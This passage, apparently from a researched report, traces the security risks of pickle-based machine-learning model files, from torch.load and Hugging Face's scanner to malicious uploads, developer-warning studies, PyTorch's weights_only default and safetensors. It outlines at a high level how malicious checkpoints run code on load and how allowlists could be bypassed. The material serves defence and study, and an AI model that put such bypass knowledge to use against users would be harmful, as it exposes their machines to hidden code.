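The first line is the addition, which uses `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The second line is the original list. Fickling's safety check flagged the first line as almost certain evidence of a malicious file. For the clean list, it reported finding nothing overtly unsafe but warned that the file might still be unsafe.

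Trail of Bits described moving away from pickle as "an easy win for security" and suggested saving the state dict as JSON, Protocol Buffers or CBOR. JSON would have been a poor choice for large models, because a weight that takes four bytes in a PyTorch file takes about ten as text, but the other two formats store numbers compactly. The difficult part would have been persuading everyone to use the same format.

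Apart from the new warning for `torch.package` that June, little changed in PyTorch, and `torch.load` continued to accept any pickle.

### Robust Intelligence and DEF CON in 2022

In *Pickle Serialization in Data Science*, published on 27 January 2022, Robust Intelligence, which sold security testing for machine learning, warned data scientists that using `torch.load` might put their machines at a risk similar to that posed by Log4j. Attackers had begun exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, a few weeks earlier. It let them run code on servers around the world, and Google reportedly had 500 engineers checking its software for the flaw.

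The post was unusually relevant to its readers because it used the line of code they typed every day and named Hugging Face's Transformers among the libraries that loaded pickles freely. The company wrote that loading files of doubtful origin had become second nature to data scientists.

But the comparison with Log4j was exaggerated. An attacker could reach a vulnerable Log4j server by sending it text, whereas a malicious model does nothing until somebody chooses to load it. Robust Intelligence also named no attackers using malicious models, while Log4j had known attackers. The post gave readers little they could do about the problem. The company wrote that pickle would not be fixed and that there was no straightforward way to detect an attack, then invited readers to contact it about its tests.

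In August an engineer on Nvidia's AI security team, who uses the name ColdwaterQ, returned to Slaviero's subject at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The abstract of *Backdooring Pickles* (ColdwaterQ, 2022) says that Python's documentation already called pickles insecure in 2011, and that machine-learning frameworks started saving models with them after that. The 20-minute talk, subtitled "A decade only made things worse", covered how to add a backdoor to a model and how to save models securely.

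### Stable Diffusion and the .ckpt extension

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run, also came out in August 2022. Hobbyists began adapting it and sharing their versions, so many people with no training in machine learning were now loading strangers' models. The files were usually PyTorch checkpoints with the extension `.ckpt`, and they contained a pickle.

TensorFlow had long used the `.ckpt` extension too, for checkpoints that hold only values. Even security analysts could confuse these with pickle-based files. In March 2023 Splunk counted 8,275 `.ckpt` files on Hugging Face, described them all as TensorFlow checkpoints, and so left them out of its total for pickle-based formats, which still came to 83.5%. Some of the omitted files were probably Stable Diffusion models.

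### Hugging Face's pickle scanner

Hugging Face responded to the danger by scanning uploads. Its documentation page on the scanner, from about the second half of 2022, describes two checks. One runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program that Hugging Face says does not cover pickle exploits. The other lists every function and class a pickle file would import, by reading the file's instructions without running them. The website shows this list beside the file and highlights suspicious names.

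For an ordinary PyTorch state dict the list is short:

```
collections.OrderedDict
torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2
torch.FloatStorage
```

The first name is a kind of table, the second is the function that assembles a tensor, and the third is the type of storage for its numbers. A user who sees only these names has good reason to think the pickle only loads weights. If the list also includes a function that runs system commands, the file is unsafe to load.

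Most of the difficulty is with names that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. For example, `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, has ordinary uses but can also help an attacker reach other functions. Python packages contain many thousands of functions, and Hugging Face says it does not actively audit them and maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Trail of Bits points out that importing a module runs the code in it, so a name can be dangerous even if the pickle never calls it.

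An attacker can run commands with functions other than `eval`, so the documentation page is wrong that an attack always leaves a trace of an `eval` import. A better method, also described on that page, is to flag any file with imports outside an approved list, because the scanner then doesn't have to recognize every dangerous function.

A scan also cannot show what the uploader intended. Splunk found 39 risky imports in a sample of more than 800 files, but stressed that the files containing them were not necessarily malicious. It estimated that fewer than 1% of all files were risky. That estimate fits the sample only if the 39 imports were in about eight files. If nearly every import was in a different file, the share of risky files could have been close to 5%.

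Hugging Face called the scan "not 100% foolproof" and told users that checking a file was their responsibility. It also advised them to load models from people they trusted, or to use the TensorFlow or Flax version of a model if one existed. Under the heading "Don't use pickle", it conceded that the format "isn't going anywhere soon", because finding a replacement that everyone liked and starting to switch would take time. It was already experimenting with one, safetensors.

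### Why the warnings changed little

Malicious model files had no known victims. In March 2023 Splunk still found "no strong evidence" that anyone was exploiting shared models for malicious purposes. It also observed that ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems, was not based on confirmed incidents, unlike the equivalent catalog for ordinary computer systems. Practitioners who had ignored every warning since 2011 had probably come to no harm. Companies behave very differently once attacks have begun, as the alarm over Log4j shows.

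However, the lack of known victims was poor evidence of safety, since an attack can be silent and hardly anyone checked the files for most of this period. It also can't fully explain why practitioners treated model files as harmless, because use of pickle stayed high after researchers had found malicious models. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) called the risk "far from resolved", and a year later pickle was still in almost half of Hugging Face's popular repositories.

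The talks at Black Hat and DEF CON were given to security people, which may also explain why a biologist or a hobbyist had never heard of the problem. PyTorch's maintainers, however, knew about the danger and decided that a warning was enough. They had put one in their own documentation in 2020, Trail of Bits had written to them directly, and KOLANICH had complained in their repository.

Some users also knew that loading model files was risky but continued to do it. declearn, a library from the French research institute Inria for training a model jointly on several machines, used `torch.save` and `torch.load` to transfer PyTorch models. Inria's *Find a safe way to share a Torch Module* calls these functions "harshly unsafe" and explains that the library issued a warning each time it prepared a model this way. The developers kept the functions because they had found "no satisfying alternative".

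Inria's case is good evidence that the lack of an alternative mattered, but only for sharing whole models. declearn already had separate functions for getting and setting the weights. The developers lacked an alternative because they also wanted to send the architecture, which could include a user's own Python classes. People who only wanted to share weights already had other formats, but they would have had to convert the files themselves and persuade recipients to do the same. Even people who wrote about the danger liked pickle's convenience. In *Dangerous Pickles*, Sangaline (2017) calls pickling "pretty great" because it works on almost anything.

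Much of the academic research on attacks against machine learning dealt with adversarial inputs, such as a photograph altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and with poisoned training data, which teaches a model something harmful. These problems were new and specific to machine learning. An academic would have had trouble presenting pickle's flaw as a discovery, because it was old and well documented.

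Splunk quotes a complaint about a mismatch between the "priorities of practitioners and the focus of researchers", and says practitioners had to guess which of many possible attacks mattered to them. This may have made an ordinary software flaw easier to overlook. But there is little evidence that it delayed a fix, since changing `torch.load` required no academic research and the people able to change it already understood the flaw.

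The best-supported explanation is that nobody took responsibility for a model file's safety all the way from its author to its user. Python's developers told programmers not to unpickle untrusted data. PyTorch's maintainers supplied a function that unpickled such data and left users to decide whether to trust it. PyTorch Hub listed models without a careful security audit, and Hugging Face scanned files but told users to check for themselves. Each position was reasonable for the organization that took it, but together they left the decision to the user, who usually knew the least about the file and was least able to examine it.

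This attitude outlasted the early warnings. In May 2025, a user asked on PyTorch's developer forum how to fix a security flaw in an old version of `torch.load`. The reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* was that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!" By then, much of the field relied on loading models from strangers.

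### The models JFrog found in 2024

At the end of February 2024, JFrog reported roughly 100 harmful models that it had found with its own scanner for PyTorch and Keras files. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras. Hugging Face had been scanning pickle files for more than a year, but *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reports that all of the models had gone undetected.

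Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* (2024) quotes JFrog as saying that the count of malicious models excluded false positives. Most of the models could still have been researchers' tests. A test that opens a connection to an outside computer does run code on the user's machine, so a scanner is right to flag it.

JFrog's count showed that dozens of models on the main hub ran hidden code when someone loaded them, so the risk was no longer hypothetical. It was less clear whether criminals were using such files against real victims, and JFrog identified none.

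A year later the security company ReversingLabs found two more malicious pickles on Hugging Face, with code that gave an outsider remote control of the machine. CNCF's *nullifAI* explains that even a broken pickle can run malicious code. Python follows the instructions as it reads them, so a harmful call near the start runs before Python reaches the damaged part and reports an error. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and the developers of Picklescan, a widely used scanner, updated it to detect threats in broken files.

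## What studies show about developers and security warnings

The researchers who loaded strangers' models despite pickle's warnings behaved much as other programmers do. Several experiments published from 2016 on tested how programmers find and use security advice, mostly for phone apps and encryption. None involved loading a model, but the participants similarly wanted code to work and often had to look elsewhere for information about its dangers.

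### Android developers with different sources of help

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment they first presented in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016). They gave 54 people in the US and Germany, most of them students, an unfinished Android app and four tasks. One task was to store a user's password, and another was to connect to a server whose security certificate named the wrong site. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked. Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each task, and the instructions did not mention security.

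One group could use only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and another only two books. The rest could use the books and any website.

| Sources allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (85.7%) | 3 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 (73.0%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (65.5%) | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51.4%) | 17 |

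The group using the official documentation and the group using Stack Overflow each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, so a much smaller percentage of its working solutions were secure. People with the official documentation solved 40% of their tasks, against 67% with Stack Overflow, and they seem to have written less insecure code partly because they got stuck more often.

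Outside a laboratory, developers who get stuck look for help elsewhere. Everyone in the free-choice group began with a Google search and opened at least one official page, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow. They read more official pages than Stack Overflow pages, but they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow as time ran out, and their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group.

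In 79% of the tasks, participants did not mention security while thinking aloud, and only four used the word "secure" or "security" in a search. Some knew they were doing something unsafe. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the code anyway. The 14 people who had worked as programmers finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

### Code copied without its warning

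People may copy code more carelessly in a timed experiment than in software they release. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for copied code in 1,305,820 apps from Google's app store. They collected 4,019 pieces of security-related code from Android discussions on Stack Overflow, labeled some as secure or insecure by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest. They then searched the apps for matching code.

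"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of the Android apps it examined, and 97.9% of those, about 197,000 apps, had at least one insecure piece. An app needed only one insecure piece to count, and the 1,161 insecure pieces tracked were fewer than a third of the total, so the result does not mean that nearly all the advice on Stack Overflow was bad. A match also can't prove where a developer found the code, since the app and the Stack Overflow answer could have a common source.

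*Snakes in Paradise?* (Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz, 2019) found insecure practices in 7.1% of 44,966 Stack Overflow answers about Python. This much lower figure covers answers on Python in general, and most programming questions have little to do with security.

Developers look for code even when they open the documentation. Gorski, Möller and colleagues tracked developers' eyes as they read documentation. The developers mostly looked at the code examples, which significantly helped them write secure solutions, according to the University of Giessen's *Paper published in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* (2021). The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, tells documentation writers that a developer who arrives from a web search may copy an example and miss a warning in the text nearby.

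The warnings about pickle probably reached so few of the people who needed them mainly because users could load a model without reading the documentation. The reference page for `torch.load` has a warning, but most users had little reason to open it. The call is a few words long and works, and people could copy it without the warning from a tutorial, a colleague's script or a model card (a model's description page on a hub).

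Programmers often look something up when they get an error. In the Android experiment, participants with access to Stack Overflow often searched for the text of an error message. But a malicious checkpoint, like a harmless one, can load without an error, so `torch.load` gave its users no error message to search for.

Loading a model also doesn't look like a security task. *I just looked for the solution!*, the paper on the eye-tracking study, notes that documentation concentrates on what a function does and almost never covers security if the function has no security purpose. Such hidden dangers make code harder to understand. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (2021), Brun, Lin and colleagues tested 129 developers on 22 Python APIs (the sets of functions that libraries offer programmers) and found that they were significantly worse at reasoning about APIs with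 hidden pitfalls. An earlier experiment with 109 developers found the same for Java, but the effect was stronger in Python.

### Five Python cryptography libraries

Better information can make code safer, and so can a library that gives programmers fewer chances to make a mistake. Acar, Backes and colleagues tested the effect of the library in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), with 256 Python developers recruited through GitHub. Each participant got one of five cryptography libraries and a few tasks, such as encrypting a text and storing the key safely.

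PyCrypto and M2Crypto left most of the technical choices to the programmer. Keyczar, PyNaCl and cryptography.io were designed to be easier to use and had more of these choices built in. Unlike the Android participants, everyone in this study had a reason to think about security, because the imaginary app was for people working in dangerous places to gather evidence of crimes such as human trafficking.

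The researchers compared the odds that a working solution was secure, meaning the ratio of secure to insecure ones. For basic encryption, the odds were about 11 times as high with PyNaCl as with PyCrypto, 19 times with cryptography.io and 25 times with Keyczar. But cryptography.io lost nearly all of this advantage in the harder tasks, where participants had to use its lower-level functions and make the choices themselves. Keyczar was so hard to use that participants produced only 23 working solutions with it, 18 of them secure.

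PyCrypto also had an unsafe default. Unless the programmer chose another encryption mode, the library used ECB, which can reveal patterns in the data. Some participants didn't specify a mode and so used ECB. Before PyTorch 2.6, `torch.load` was also unsafe by default.

Developers' choice of cipher depended heavily on where they found example code. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them mentioned blog or Stack Overflow posts that had insecure code. The top Google results for encryption with PyCrypto used DES. For M2Crypto, the top results used AES, a strong cipher, and no M2Crypto users chose a weak one, even though the library's official documentation had no examples. It is less clear whether the PyCrypto users ignored a warning, because Acar and colleagues write in one place that PyCrypto's documentation discouraged DES and in another that it described DES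 as secure.

*The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) studied whether reordering search results could make software safer. This would help people who never read a warning, but only a search company could do it.

In 78 of 396 cases in the cryptography experiment, or about 20%, a participant believed that a working solution was secure when it was not. These participants had no reason to look for a warning, since they thought they had solved the problem. Experience with Python made no noticeable difference to how secure the solutions were.

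### Warnings shown while the code runs

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) changed the PyCrypto library so that it printed a warning whenever a program used weak encryption. The warning included the file and line, an explanation of the danger, secure code to use instead, and instructions for turning the warning off.

Fifty-three Python developers completed two encryption tasks, 26 of them using a version of the library that warned about insecure encryption and the rest using the original. The warning appeared in 11 solutions, and participants made eight of these secure. With the original library, 22 solutions used encryption that would have triggered the warning, and only one of these ended up secure. Everyone who was shown the warning noticed it, though one person tried to suppress it and two ignored it.

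The paper's main result, that 73% of the participants who got the advice fixed their code, comes from these eight cases out of 11. The difference between the groups is too large to plausibly be chance, but with so few cases, the true percentage could easily be 40% or 90%. The warning also missed half of the insecure cases in its group.

A similar warning for model files would usually be a false alarm, unlike PyCrypto's warning about weak encryption, which was always justified. Most calls to `torch.load` open harmless files, often ones the user has made. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of the code that researchers publish with their papers, describes programs that save the result of a long computation with pickle and load it on the next run. The danger depends on who can change the saved file, which the loader can't determine. People who see a warning for every harmless file may stop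 reading it. Gorski and colleagues did not test this, because each participant used the library only briefly.

Warnings about pickle files can also come too late. A developer who sees a warning about weak encryption can fix the program before anyone uses it, but a malicious pickle runs its code during the load, so a message shown just before gives the user no time to react. Unless the loader stops and waits for an answer, the warning can protect the user only from later files.

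Gorski and colleagues thought the most important part of a security warning was a good way to fix the problem, and their own warning included replacement code. Until 2022, a warning in `torch.load` could not have offered a replacement, because PyTorch had no restricted loader to recommend. Its documentation included advice that users load only data they trusted. A researcher who needed a stranger's checkpoint could follow this advice by deciding to trust the stranger, but that did not make the file any safer.

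### Warnings compared with safe defaults

| Protection | Whom it reaches | What the user has to do | Main weakness for model files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning in the documentation | People who open the page and read it | Judge the file and find a safer way to load it | People copy the call without the warning |
| Warning when the code runs | Anyone who runs the call and sees its output | Read the message and change the code | Frequent false alarms, and the attack may already have happened |
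| Safe default | Anyone with a recent enough version | Usually nothing | Some useful files no longer load, so people turn it off |

A warning on a separate page can protect only the users who open that page. If one in five users opens it, and they respond as well as Gorski's participants did, the warning would protect about 15% of all users (0.2 × 0.73). The one in five is an assumption, and 73% is probably too high for a warning that offers no replacement code. But even a perfectly written warning could not protect more than 20% of users in this example, so better wording has limited value if few people see it.

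None of these experiments compared all three kinds of protection on the same task. The best evidence for defaults is the cryptography experiment, where libraries that made the choices for developers did much better on security. Acar and colleagues also cite work by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt, who compared versions of a web application built with different tools. Automatic protections improved security, but programmers often forgot or neglected the ones they had to switch on.

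Safe defaults also have gaps. Kellas and colleagues tested PyTorch's restricted loader on the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. About 15% had a model that the loader could not load. These models included a harmless one for flair, a language-processing library whose own loading function turns the restriction off. Someone who calls that function gets no protection from PyTorch's default and may never see that another programmer has disabled it.

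A new default also doesn't protect people who keep an old version. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads of Keras after version 3.9 had fixed a serious flaw in model loading, and found that several versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer ones. Download counts are an imperfect measure, since automated systems can fetch the same version many times, but they suggest that a fix can take years to reach everyone.

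Despite these gaps, a safe default protects people loading model files better than a warning does, because it doesn't depend on them knowing about pickle. Warnings are still useful when the default blocks a file and the user has to decide whether to override it. PyTorch eventually used both, adding a warning at loading time in 2024 before changing the default.

### Code from AI assistants

Programmers now also get example code from AI assistants, which learn from public code and can reproduce its flaws. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) examines how insecure training data affects the code a model writes. One of its test prompts asks for a function that deserializes data from a file. The researchers checked whether the answer used pickle or marshal, and their example of a safe answer reads JSON. They ran each prompt three times on each of two versions of a model, so this prompt produced six answers,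 too few to estimate how often assistants in general suggest pickle.

An AI coding assistant can use the safer loader. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training AI coding agents to write secure software, describes a repair to Keras, where a model file could run code through a pickled PyTorch module. The human developers' fix refused all such modules in safe mode. One AI solution loaded them with `weights_only=True` and allowed only module classes the program had already imported. Harmless modules still worked, and the loader rejected a pickle that tried to call anything else. The original test would have failed this solution because it required an error message. A better test planted code in a file and checked whether the code ran.

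But in that case the task was to fix a security flaw. A user who asks an assistant to load a checkpoint usually doesn't mention security, and the Android experiment suggests that this omission matters, at least for people. There is little published evidence on how often assistants suggest an unrestricted `torch.load` in response to an ordinary request.

### A survey of people who load models

Digregorio and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners how they felt about loading shared models. They recruited respondents through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies, without revealing that the survey was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the analysis covers the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity, and 11 in related fields such as data science and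 robotics. On average, they rated their machine-learning expertise at 3.47 out of 5.

The respondents rated how comfortable they were, from 1 to 10, with each of four short scripts that loaded a model. They also chose reasons for any discomfort, such as biased data, ethical concerns or security risks.

| Script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
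| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, though the one for Keras was much larger. Thirty-nine respondents (74%) said that using a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans models, would make them more comfortable.

The two scripts with protection turned off are the most informative. Both could run an attacker's code, but 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. The option names may explain much of the difference. Turning off something called "safe mode" sounds dangerous, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a request for a more complete file. Respondents may also have known one library better than the other, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

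The study also cannot show that the 25 people who did not report this worry about PyTorch were unaware of the danger. They were giving reasons for discomfort, and some may have imagined a file from a source they trusted. Still, nearly half of a group with experience of shared models did not mention the main security problem with an unrestricted pickle, even though the option was visible in the script. Developers reading older scripts, which had no such option, had even less to alert them to the problem.

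With Keras's safe mode on, only four of the 44 respondents outside cybersecurity still worried about code execution. Digregorio and colleagues call this trust misplaced because they had found three ways around the protection. Their criticism is partly fair. Safe mode does block the simplest attack, so people were right to feel safer. But they were more comfortable with it than with PyTorch's `weights_only`, which accepts a much narrower range of content. The researchers suggest that respondents may have seen an extra risk in getting the PyTorch model's code separately, which the survey had said they would need to do.

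The survey's 53 respondents are too few to represent the field, and people who answer such requests may differ from those who don't. The significance tests can rule out chance but not this kind of bias. The questions also measured comfort rather than behavior, and someone who feels uneasy about a file may load it anyway, just as the Android participants used code they knew was bad. The results were published in 2025, after years of publicity about malicious models, so respondents had probably heard more about the danger than practitioners had a few years earlier.

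No study appears to have measured what machine-learning practitioners believed about model files before 2021. Claims about that period rest on indirect evidence, such as manuals, tutorials, forum posts and the formats people used. These sources show what practitioners could have read and what they did, but rarely what they thought. A researcher who loaded someone else's checkpoint in 2018 may never have heard that pickle could run code, may have known and trusted the author, or may have ignored the risk because of a deadline. A clearer warning would have helped mainly in the first case, while a safe default could have protected her in all three.

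## PyTorch's change of default, 2022 to 2026

PyTorch's developers added a restricted loader in version 1.13, late in 2022, but left it off by default for more than two years. Users had for years been saving checkpoints with a function that accepted any object, so the restricted loader was bound to fail on some harmless files. The developers had to decide how many of these failures to accept in order to block malicious files.

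### What `weights_only` allows

Users turned the restriction on by writing `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)`. According to PyTorch's notes on the change, the loader would then build only numbers, strings, Booleans, `None`, lists, tuples and dictionaries, along with tensors, their storages and sizes, and model parameters. These types are enough to load an ordinary state dict.

The restricted unpickler checks each function name it reads against a list inside PyTorch, and stops with an error if the name is missing. Unlike the standard unpickler, it imports nothing when it reads the name. Loading a file containing a call to `print` or to a function that runs a system command therefore fails before the call happens. The loader is close to the unpickler for built-in types only that Jeremy Hylton had wanted for Python in 2001, but it also accepts tensors.

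The developers also provided an environment variable, a setting outside the program, that forced the restriction on every call to `torch.load`. From 2022 on, a cluster administrator could have used it to protect all the cluster's users without changing their code, though some of their jobs would have failed.

### Why the option stayed off

Nelson Elhage's explanation was that the option could only break things for a user with no attacker. A rough calculation supports him. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they could analyze, or 15.4%, had a model that the restricted loader would refuse. If each refusal takes ten minutes to sort out, the restriction adds an average of about a minute and a half of work per model. If a malicious file takes up two working weeks of its victim's time, or 4,800 minutes, the restriction saves time overall only if more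 than one model in about 3,100 is malicious. The ten minutes and the two weeks are guesses, but in 2022 nobody had evidence of malicious models at anything like that rate, so leaving the option off was a reasonable choice for an individual researcher.

PyTorch's developers had reasons to favor a strict default even if few users would have chosen one for themselves. A refused file wastes ten minutes of a user's time, but only until somebody repairs the file or the library that made it. Stolen credentials can harm people who never loaded the model. Attackers take defaults into account, so the number of malicious files depends partly on how easily such files work. The developers also had reason to give plenty of notice, because most of the repair work fell on the maintainers of other libraries.

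### Version 2.6 and the ByteDance intern

From version 2.4, in 2024, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. That November, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the change had reached the nightly builds, the test versions that precede a release. Version 2.6 came out on 29 January 2025 with the new default, which PyTorch (2025) called an "important security improvement" that would break compatibility.

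The announcement of November 2024 cited a recent example of the danger, in which an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into model checkpoints. The incident was probably not the reason for the change, since the warnings had started with version 2.4. But it was a better example than another suspicious upload to Hugging Face, because PyTorch's documentation told people to load only data they trusted, and people normally trust checkpoints from their own company's cluster. Elhage had thought pickle was basically fine as long as a team used it only for its own files, which assumes that nobody on the team or with access to its storage is an attacker. A restricted loader would have blocked only the code in the checkpoints, and according to the announcement the intern also used other methods.

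NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, had made a similar change in 2019, when its loading function, `np.load`, began to refuse pickled objects unless the caller set `allow_pickle=True`. This was an easier decision than PyTorch's because most users' files still loaded. NumPy's file format stores an ordinary array as a short header and raw numbers, and uses pickle only for arrays of arbitrary Python objects. Every file from `torch.save` contained a pickle, even if it held only weights, so PyTorch's developers couldn't just disable pickle and had to write an unpickler safe enough to use by default.

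### Files that stopped loading

The announcement and the current documentation describe what happens to different kinds of checkpoint:

| Contents of the file | Default since version 2.6 | What PyTorch suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State dict of ordinary tensors | Loads | Nothing to do |
| NumPy arrays alongside the weights | Fails | Add the missing types and functions to the list, if trusted |
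| A researcher's own kind of tensor | Fails | The same |
| A whole model saved as one object | Fails | Set `weights_only=False` |

Someone who gets an error can therefore extend the list or abandon it. This example, adapted from PyTorch's documentation, does both:

```python
import torch

class MyTensor(torch.Tensor):                # a researcher's own kind of tensor
    pass

torch.save(MyTensor(torch.randn(2, 3)), "t.pt")

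torch.load("t.pt")                           # error: MyTensor is not on the list
torch.load("t.pt", weights_only=False)       # loads, with no restrictions at all

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([MyTensor]):
    torch.load("t.pt")                       # loads, with one addition to the list
```

Extending the list is the safer choice, but it can take several attempts. PyTorch has a function that reports the forbidden names in a file without running the file, but it misses types that Python creates only during loading, such as NumPy's number types. A user who has approved every name it reports may therefore get another error, and the type named in that error depends on the version of NumPy. At each step the user has to judge whether an unfamiliar function is safe. Setting `weights_only=False` takes a few seconds and nearly always works.

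The error message lists this quick solution first, with a warning that loading without the restriction "will likely succeed, but it can result in arbitrary code execution" and an instruction to do so only with a file from a trusted source. The order is unfortunate, because people in a hurry try the first suggestion. Still, the message is an improvement on the old warning box, because people who have never opened the documentation see it when they have to decide, before any forbidden function has run. It also gives them text to search for, which an unrestricted load never did.

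People who searched for help often found advice to turn the protection off. One GitHub issue concerned FastSAM, a model that outlines objects in images. Its official checkpoint contained a whole model, which used a class from the Ultralytics library that was not on PyTorch's list of allowed classes. The person who reported the error suggested adding `weights_only=False` to two calls inside a function named `torch_safe_load`, and argued that this was safe because the checkpoint came from the official release. That is fair for the official file, provided nobody has replaced it. But the change would apply to every file the function opens, including any downloaded from a stranger, which would make the function's name misleading.

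In another issue, a user could not load a checkpoint containing both a model's state and its optimizer's state. The user concluded that the new default allowed only the model's weights and also proposed `weights_only=False`. This diagnosis was probably wrong, because an optimizer's state is normally a nested table of tensors and numbers, which the restricted loader accepts. Something else in the file more likely caused the failure. The option's name is misleading, since the restricted loader has always allowed more than weights.

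Two issues are too few to show how common this response was. But Kellas and colleagues report that library maintainers have also disabled the restriction to keep old models working, partly under pressure from users. The 219 repositories with refused models were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month, so a maintainer who left the restriction on could expect many complaints.

Some projects instead turned the restriction on explicitly. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, a program for running models from many libraries, had scripts that loaded PyTorch checkpoints. onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* describes a 2026 change that did this in two of them. Even after the change of default, the explicit setting protects people who still have an older PyTorch.

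PyTorch's two environment variables also favor the safe setting. One forces the restriction on every call, including those that ask for `weights_only=False`, while the other removes it only from calls that leave the option unset. A user who needs to open old files can therefore relax the default for a program without affecting calls where the developer asked for protection.

PyTorch later changed the default for downloaded code too. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, `torch.hub.load` used to download and run code from an unfamiliar GitHub repository after showing a warning. Since version 2.11 it asks the user for confirmation first.

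### A different allowlist for each library

Kellas and colleagues counted only 36 distinct forbidden functions across the 219 repositories, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Adding all 36 to PyTorch's list of allowed functions would be risky, because a single function as versatile as `getattr` could let attackers get around the list.

Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, examines each library's source code to list the classes and functions its models need, then allows only those when loading a model from that library. This lets flair models use flair's functions without allowing other libraries' models to use them. In a test with 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones and stopped all the malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to the loading time. PyTorch's loader opened 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

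PickleBall still refused a fifth of the harmless models, and an attacker might be able to misuse a function that a library needs. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) also object in *SafePickle* that somebody has to prepare a policy for every library and have models known to be harmless to check it against. A company that uses five libraries could reasonably do this, but a hobbyist seems less likely to do it before trying out a new model.

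### Limits of the restricted loader

Ji'an Zhou found two flaws in the restricted loader itself. The first, CVE-2025-32434, let a file run code despite the restriction in versions before 2.6 (GitHub Advisory Database, *PyTorch*, 2025). The second, CVE-2026-24747, was a memory-corruption flaw fixed in version 2.10 (GitHub Advisory Database, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, 2026). The first flaw was worst for careful users, who had set `weights_only=True` and believed it protected them. Upgrading to version 2.6 fixed the first flaw, but not everyone could upgrade. One user, who asked PyTorch's developers about it in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, had tried to copy ten changes from version 2.6 into version 2.1.2 and got a series of test errors.

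According to PyTorch's documentation, a malicious file can still crash the program or use up the machine's resources even with the restriction in place, and it may be able to corrupt memory. A file can also contain permitted objects with harmful values. For example, a program might use numbers from the file as positions in an array, and wrong positions could make it read or write outside the array. These attacks take much more skill than naming a system command in a pickle, so the restriction is still valuable.

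### How safetensors works

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, shortly before PyTorch's restricted loader appeared. Its developers replaced the file format and left pickle alone. For the small two-layer model from earlier, with 13 weights, a safetensors file would look like this:

```
8 bytes     length of the header
header      {"l0.bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2],    "data_offsets": [0, 8]},
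             "l0.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 4], "data_offsets": [8, 40]},
             "l1.bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1],    "data_offsets": [40, 44]},
             "l1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1, 2], "data_offsets": [44, 52]}}
52 bytes    the 13 numbers, 4 bytes each
```

Each entry in the header gives a tensor's name, the type of its numbers, its dimensions, and the positions where its bytes start and end. The loader reads the header's length, then the header, then the numbers. No field can hold the name of a function to call. *Loading a safetensors file with pure torch only* (Narsil, 2022) loads a file this way in a short Python script, without the safetensors library.

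A format this simple is also much easier to check than pickle. Safetensors has been through independent security audits, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure on that basis. The header is limited to 100 MB so that a malformed file can't fill the computer's memory during loading.

Safetensors also had advantages unrelated to security. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a program can map tensors directly from disk into memory without making another copy, and can read a single tensor without loading the rest of the file. With a large model, this saves time and memory on every load. The restricted loader lacked these advantages, which may be one reason people adopted safetensors voluntarily while hardly anyone turned on `weights_only`.

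Unlike pickle, safetensors can't record that two tensors share memory, because its header gives each tensor its own range of bytes. When Hugging Face's function for saving PyTorch models finds such tensors, it drops one of the names, and the program that loads the model has to restore the sharing. This usually causes no trouble for models with standard architecture code, but a researcher with an unusual arrangement of shared weights has to take more care than with `torch.save`.

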